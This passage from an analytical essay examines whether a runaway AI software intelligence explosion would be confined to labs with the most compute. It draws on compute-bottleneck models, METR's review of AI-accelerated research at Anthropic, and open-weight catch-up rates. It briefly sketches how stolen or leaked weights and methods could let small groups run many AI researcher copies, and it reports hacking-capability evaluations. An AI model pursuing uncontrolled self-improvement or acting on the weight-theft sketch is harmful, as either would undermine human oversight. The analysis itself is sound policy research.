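| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embeddings | No | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | No | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two methods expected to need scale simplify attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. They made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. The other methods keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range, represent word order, or use the chip's memory better. Josephson cites the combined gain of about 3.5x from these other methods as evidence that progress can continue on fixed hardware.

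But that figure comes from the smaller model, and a model about twice the size had only half the combined gain. The supposedly scale-independent methods may therefore be worth less in large models. The experiments are too limited to establish either pattern, because they cover only two sizes and stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas the full-sized version of the model takes about 600,000. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. It reached a lower loss with sparse attention (3.418) than without it (3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

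Josephson bases his main conclusion more on the history of the field. He estimates that methods that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, with the Transformer contributing far more than any other, and infers that the biggest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

The history of the Transformer only partly supports this, because its benefits grew enormously with scale but its inventors did not need large experiments to notice them. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original translation experiments that a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP matched or beat a rival trained with 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, more than 20 times as much. One H100 running at full speed could finish the Transformer's training run in an hour. They acknowledge that researchers may first find a method in small experiments even if its full benefit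 depends on scale.

### How much past progress depended on scale?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of about 22,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, adding and removing researchers' improvements to the Transformer since 2017. Most improvements gave less than 2x each. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave 7.9x in a small model, rather than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains.

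The gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, on the other hand, widened with compute. Extended to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, their curves give the following estimates:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
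| Total | about 3,360x |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. On these estimates, a decade of research made the largest developers thousands of times more efficient, but it might have made a developer training with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP only 20 times more efficient.

The estimates depend on extending the curves about four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. If the true difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The finding that scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held in every variation the researchers tried.

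The share might even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant 2x gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates a gain of 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

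### Better data as a rival explanation

After reviewing the evidence on software progress, Epoch AI concludes that scale-dependent methods and better training data were both important, but it is not sure that either fully accounts for the measured gains. It considers the results from Gundlach and colleagues substantial evidence but is wary of relying on one study with such small experiments. It also points to a year in which models improved although training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

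In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the data explanation directly. They trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newer data gave a 12x gain and the newer designs gave a 3.7x gain.

This seems to favour outsiders, because testing a new way of filtering text on a small model takes little compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could make this kind of progress just by trying many changes to the data and measuring the results.

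However, small models may benefit more than large ones from careful filtering. They have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until no filtering at all was best. Patel and Han also think newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible (for instance, by keeping them stable), a benefit that an experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP can't measure.

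### Predicting large results from small tests

Josephson reports a reply to the argument from scale by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who argues that researchers may not need frontier-scale tests if they can extrapolate from smaller ones. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few projects worldwide now run at the frontier. Josephson accepts this but answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Barnett's figures for 2024 fit this answer fairly well, since they are tiny next to a frontier training run but far beyond what a single machine could handle.

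Researchers usually extrapolate by training models of several sizes and measuring how a method's gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper scaling curve this way in three days, using eight older Nvidia chips. They warn that a scale-dependent method may look modest in early tests, but their experiment shows that a series of small runs can reveal a growing gain that a single run would miss. Their task was easier because they already knew which design would win.

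Other work supports careful extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds predictable scaling even in models with a few million parameters, if researchers tune them rigorously and extrapolate carefully. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that some reinforcement learning methods that look best on small budgets fall behind on large ones. The researchers could still identify the methods that scale well by fitting curves to the early part of training.

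Small tests can also overstate a method's benefit. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimisers could also reverse late in a run, so stopping early could mean choosing the wrong one. This is a problem for loops like autoresearch, which evaluate every change after five minutes of training.

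Small effects require more accurate extrapolation than large ones. In the power-law example above, the new method gained about 1,300x at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the gain would be about 200x or 7,600x, and the method would still be worth adopting. Most discoveries are much smaller. Dario Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, says that frontier companies frequently find gains of around 1.2x. If a 1.2x multiplier at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP fell by 3% with every tenfold increase in compute, it would become a slight disadvantage at 10<sup>26</sup>. Small tests can therefore identify a few very large improvements more reliably than they can rank many small ones.

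Automated researchers might be better than people at using small tests to find methods that work at frontier scale. They could run many more series of small tests, tune each method properly and perhaps develop better theories of why some methods scale. Epoch AI accepts that they might find methods that look poor in small tests but scale very well, or many improvements that work at any scale. But it suspects that both are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. That is a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence about what much faster or more capable researchers could find.

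Small-scale tests of some methods produce almost nothing to extrapolate from. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right, because otherwise there is no success to reward. Epoch AI points out that such training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. But an outsider today can test a new form of reinforcement learning on a much more capable open-weight model, as the R-Zero researchers did with small Qwen models.

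### From a good idea to a stronger model

An outsider who correctly predicts that a method will work at frontier scale still doesn't have a frontier model. Suppose a group discovers a method that makes training 10 times as efficient and has 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to spend, which would cost roughly $190,000 to $280,000. Its model would be as good as one trained the old way with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. If the group publishes the method, larger developers can use it too. If the method is scale-dependent, they will gain more from it than the group did.

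DeepSeek-V3 shows how far efficient methods can take a developer with restricted access to chips. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, the run would cost $5.6 million to $8.4 million at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, not counting earlier experiments.

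The need to train from scratch mostly affects new model designs and new pretraining data. A group with a better post-training method can apply it to an open-weight model. Barnett left post-training out of his catalogue, and he notes that it has generally used much less compute than pretraining, although this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Neither he nor Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to discover post-training methods or how their benefits change with scale, so there is least evidence about the training research that outsiders can most easily use.

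## Would runaway software progress happen inside the labs with the most compute?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI-made software improvements drive accelerating AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The main reason to doubt that anyone with a few chips could start one is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note.

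### How better software could feed on itself

A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. They should find the next improvement sooner, but it will probably also be harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this balance with an equation:

speed of improvement = *θ* × *A*<sup>*φ*</sup> × *F*<sup>*λ*</sup>

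*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *F* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects further progress. If *φ* is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last at the same level of effort. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. At *λ* = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress.

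Suppose AI systems do all the research and lack nothing they need. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, and progress accelerates if

*φ* + *λ* > 1

Economists also write this condition as *λ*/(1 − *φ*) > 1, where the left side is the return to research effort.

For example, take *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 0.5, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years, though a real system would reach physical limits first. If *φ* were −1, the doublings would take one year, two years, four years and so on, so progress would keep slowing.

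Davidson thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if compute doesn't limit progress. Whitfill and Wu are less sure and call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

### A ceiling set by compute

To include experiments, Davidson borrows a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

*Y* = (*aK*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour by people and AI systems, and *a* is the weight on compute, which he sets at 0.5. The parameter *p* describes how well labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *p*). Let *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 for the lab with the most compute today.

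If *p* is negative, *L*<sup>*p*</sup> shrinks toward zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches *a*<sup>1/*p*</sup> × *K*. With *p* = −0.2, that is

0.5<sup>−5</sup> × 1 = 32

Unlimited AI researchers could therefore make the leading lab's progress at most 32 times as fast as it is now. At that speed, a year of progress at the present rate would take about 11 days.

For a group with 1% of the leading lab's compute, the ceiling is 32 × 0.01 = 0.32. Even with unlimited researchers, the group would need about three years to make the progress the leading lab now makes in one. The result depends heavily on *p*.

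| *p* | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling for the leading lab | Ceiling with 1% of its compute | Share of compute needed to reach the leading lab's present pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none | any |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.32 | 3% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 18% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 50% |

At *p* = 0 the formula becomes *Y* = *K*<sup>0.5</sup> × *L*<sup>0.5</sup>, which has no ceiling. The small group could match the leading lab's present pace with 100 times that lab's present research labour, because √(0.01 × 100) = 1. At *p* = −1, even the leading lab can only double its pace, so nobody gets an explosion.

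An explosion could therefore be confined to the largest labs only if *p* lies in a fairly narrow range. If *p* is much below −0.2, compute limits the large labs too. If it is much above −0.2, a group with 1% of the compute could in principle progress faster than the frontier does today. Even at −0.2, the large labs include any developer with more than about 3% of the leader's compute, which may be quite a few companies.

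Unlimited labour is a generous assumption, though, because AI researchers also run on chips. A group with 1% of the chips and equally good models can run about 1% as many of them. With 1% of both inputs, the formula gives 1% of the pace for every value of *p*. The gap would be smaller if large labs waste more effort on duplicated work. At *λ* = 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of effort, so the group would move at 10% of the pace instead of 1%. Compute therefore affects who gets there first, even if it doesn't limit how far progress can go.

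### Four labs, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from the behaviour of AI companies. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips should buy a lot more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute.

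In their first model, the input that matters is total research compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 28% more research compute per employee. An elasticity above 1 means that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on how much progress additional research labor can produce.

In the second model, progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

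The two answers differ because compute has become much cheaper while training runs have become much bigger. A fixed amount of compute now costs less relative to a researcher's wage, but a frontier experiment costs more.

Whether an explosion is plausible depends on the choice of model. In the earlier example, with *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 0.5, progress accelerates if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of 0.5, growth is steady. If it is below 1, growth eventually slows, and only a *φ* above 1 could prevent that. Whitfill and Wu find such a value fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

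The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which probably helps explain why that regression fits so well.

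The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The two sources may define research differently. An error of this kind would change the estimated elasticity only if the ratio shifted over the decade. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists who wrote the later paper, which describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

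### Is the ceiling as low as it looks?

Estimates of *p* from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a figure of −0.4, from US manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson disputes applying such figures to AI research.

Some of his objections are about measurement. The estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise research labour by several powers of ten. Most also measure effects within about a year. Long-run estimates are closer to 0, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers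 how much faster AI would progress if a company's median researchers were all as good as its best, and the median guess was six times.

These are good reasons to distrust −0.4. They don't show that the true value is close to 0, and eight guesses are thin evidence.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments a lab can run is not fixed, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, developers also use the better algorithms in their largest training runs. Frontier models therefore become more capable, and an experiment near the frontier takes as large a share of the developers' chips as before.

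Davidson's answer, which Josephson reported, is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests, and that progress has not slowed even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. This counts against the view that extra labour is useless without more large experiments. But staff numbers at frontier developers also grew two- to threefold a year in the recent period that Cunningham and colleagues cover, so steady progress is compatible with a moderate shortage of experiments.

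Another objection is that a low ceiling is implausible. Davidson thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress at least tenfold, which would rule out values of *p* below about −0.3. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, but nobody has seen such a situation. He concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

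The objection he gives most weight is that the formula treats progress as limited by its weakest link. There may be several separate routes to better AI, such as small experiments, better scaffolds or models that generate their own training data, and progress could continue even if just one of them avoided the shortage of compute. But so far, scaffold loops have tended to level off, and small models that train on problems they generate have often got worse after a few rounds. Much more capable researchers might do better.

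Davidson concludes that *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance to an explosion in which software progress is worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, with no new hardware. He also thinks the exact value in his range matters little early on. The difference is modest with 100 times the present labour, when the leading lab's pace would be 6 times today's at *p* = −0.2 and 10 times at *p* = 0. It is much larger with 100,000 times the present labour, when the figures are 20 and 316.

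If Davidson is right, large labs are more likely to have an explosion, but their compute protects their lead less well, because a small group can also take a route that avoids compute-heavy experiments. Anyone who argues for frontier-only rules because runaway progress is likely and only frontier labs have the compute for it is relying on two claims that are in tension and are compatible only for some values of *p*.

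### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute over *p* by asking how strongly AI now speeds up AI research. They multiply three quantities:

return to research effort × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

If the product is above 1, AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more human staff or compute. Below 1, the acceleration fades unless those inputs grow.

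The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so its estimate of the return to research effort is about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the next tripling to happen just as quickly, those 7 points would have to triple research productivity, which requires a compounding increase of about 15% per point.

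One estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is that research productivity has risen about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points raise it about 1.9-fold, well short of threefold. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6.

This suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Two members of the team, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The paper lists one estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, counting every stage of training. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster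 than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 5 to 10 times in Naam's estimate. Naam's estimate corresponds to a feedback ratio of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial improvement would lead to a total gain of only 1.1 to 1.25 times its own size, compared with 2.5 times at a ratio of 0.6. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but both imply that progress would not yet run away without more people and chips.

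A stronger feedback loop could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the other parts limit overall progress. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI systems cut the compute for one step to almost nothing, training would still need about half the original compute, and any further progress would have to come from the other step. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. AI may also become much better at tasks that a program can score, including much AI research, without improving as much at other work.

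Measurements of today's speed-up can't yet show where the compute ceiling is. In July a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that AI would double the overall pace of research at Anthropic once it made individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If that is equivalent to 3.5 times the labour, Davidson's formula gives 1.87 times the original pace at *p* = 0 and 1.80 times at *p* = −0.2. Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to tell those apart, yet *p* = 0 implies no ceiling, while *p* = −0.2 implies a ceiling of 32 times the original pace.

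### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 11-week assessment is the closest look outsiders have had at such a loop. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure might be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times as fast.

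The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Public releases alone would have given weaker evidence that progress was speeding up.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast may not do 12 times as much useful research. If the figure were accurate, Davidson's formula would give a pace of 3.0 at *p* = −0.2 and 1.8 at *p* = −1, so only a doubling of the pace would suggest that compute was already a serious limit.

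METR looked for limits more directly and saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding is also about a company with an enormous supply of chips, and a group with 1% as many could run short much sooner.

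#### Could growing compute explain the speed-up?

Some observers had suggested compute as a possible cause of an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also lists more training compute as a likely factor. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but it kept the details secret.

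METR, which saw Anthropic's internal compute figures, later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This partly answers Todd's worry for the period since October 2025. Training compute presumably kept contributing to progress as it grew, but its growth hadn't sped up. Dean Ball's objection about inference compute still stands. If Anthropic's agents did most of the extra work, AI assistance and more compute are partly the same explanation.

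METR's baseline is another weak point. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. It also thought other causes played a large part in late 2025.

#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree, as METR admitted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

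Readers have drawn very different conclusions from what remains. The blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR learned from Anthropic that AI mainly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Doubling the pace of progress once also doesn't show that each doubling will bring the next one sooner. The assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up research at a company like Anthropic, but weak evidence about whether the process will run away.

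### First there, or only there?

The largest labs have more of nearly everything that runaway software progress would need. They can use their best models months before anyone else. They have the chips for large experiments, and they keep some research methods secret that competitors would presumably copy at once. They can also run far more agents. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That is an offhand estimate, but even a factor of 100 would be a large advantage in Davidson's formula.

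Cunningham and colleagues model a second loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This is not strictly a software explosion, because the hardware also grows. But a successful lab could widen its lead in compute as its software improves, while a small group that sells nothing has to rely on the chips it has.

Runaway software progress, if it happens at all, would therefore very likely happen first in one of these labs. An outsider would have to overcome disadvantages in models, chips and knowledge at the same time.

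The claim that runaway software progress could happen *only* in the labs with the most compute is much harder to defend, because outsiders can obtain several of these advantages. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A thief would get the trained model without paying for the training run, but would still need chips to run it. At about 25 chips per copy, a group with 1,000 chips could run about 40 copies, each working on several tasks at once. That would be enough for a serious research project but not for a workforce of millions.

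A developer can also release a model's weights deliberately, and open-weight models have so far followed the best closed ones after a delay. Staff who leave take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed. This could save a new employer many experiments, the input that small groups lack most.

Anthropic's explanation for its redactions suggests that such knowledge is valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also gave commercial reasons, and may have had in mind rivals with similar amounts of compute. But if he is right, at least some other developers are behind partly because they don't know what Anthropic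 knows, so chips alone don't explain the gap.

Timing matters here as well. If an explosion took only a few months, a leak half a year later would come too late to affect who had it first. It could still allow a second one elsewhere. Suppose a lab achieves the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's definition and its methods then get out. For a group with 1% of that lab's compute, the same methods would be worth

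0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

times the compute that the lab had when its explosion began. The real figure would probably be lower, since some of the best methods may work less well on a small scale. But even if the group got only a thousandth of the benefit, it would have as much effective compute as the leading lab had at the start.

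## How fast does the compute requirement fall within others' reach?

A small group can get to where the leading lab is today by waiting, even without leaked methods. Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and some release the weights of models that match older closed ones. The claim that a dangerous loop requires frontier-scale compute could therefore be true when a legislature acts on it and false three years later.

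These trends help different groups. Those that only want to run and modify a capable model have to wait for a developer to release one, while those that want to train their own have to wait until they can afford the compute.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

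The lag for a single model can be quite different. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was roughly five to eight months behind. But the confidence interval for K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so this estimate could be off by months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked only at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that AISI thinks would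 take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months.

AISI warns that these figures do not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight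 model for hacking, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* (2026) measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight one reached each score on 17 benchmarks. The current lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. The researchers suspect that the lag on real work is even longer. Private benchmarks may overstate the lag, though, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

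It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The same researchers found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data in which the general gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

All these figures compare recent open-weight models with older closed ones. A legislator would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, but nobody can measure that yet. That time also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their models' weights. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, but not those of its larger Qwen3-Max.

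### How fast does the training requirement fall?

The best-known estimate, from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute requirement halves every eight months, or falls about 3x a year. It covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it excludes later gains from training models to reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures, a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei and an estimate of 3x based on the falling price of using open models. The price-based estimate gives limited support to the other two, because the price of running models and the compute needed to train them may fall at different rates.

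A newer estimate, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is about 6x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, *C*. They assume that among models trained in the same way,

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* describes how much extra compute helps, and *b* describes the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. For frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, which gives

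e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The weak point is *k*, which comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations give rates of 5x and 4x a year, and the third gives 20x. The researchers distrusted the 20x figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1x to 50x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Scher looked at a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16x a year,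 and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60x.

The rates for individual levels ran from 2x to about 30,000x a year, which shows that the method is fragile. At one level, the first model was Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used far more compute than that score required, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. Critics also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

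Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x. A review of all these studies in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10x a year for software progress in general, with a range of 2x to 50x.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

The MIRI figures are higher partly because Scher measured catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that anyone needs to repeat what somebody has already done, while frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements help the leaders do something new.

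A follower knows that the goal is possible and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. It can copy published methods and skip the approaches that failed. The leader had to spend compute on those failures, and to get there first it may also have used far more than the goal required.

A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of an older Google language model called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which is appropriate here because a follower doesn't have to train the stronger model. Leaders benefit much less because they have no stronger model to copy. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final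 training run alone, and a distilled model's capability also depends on compute used for other models. Scher included them because followers will use distillation whenever they can.

In Epoch AI's model data, Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 after an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training. Less than seven months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/86 as much. Some of this drop reflects Grok 4's inefficiency, since GPT-5 beat it within a month with about an eighth of its compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

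Followers can catch up this fast only if a more advanced developer lets others use its models. If the leading companies kept their best models for internal use, followers would have fewer outputs to train on and would probably catch up more slowly.

### When does the claim expire?

Suppose that a dangerous loop requires a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour and 30% of peak speed, that costs about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. If the requirement fell fiftyfold, to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the run would cost $19 million to $28 million, which many start-ups could raise. The wait is

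years = ln(50) / ln(yearly fall)

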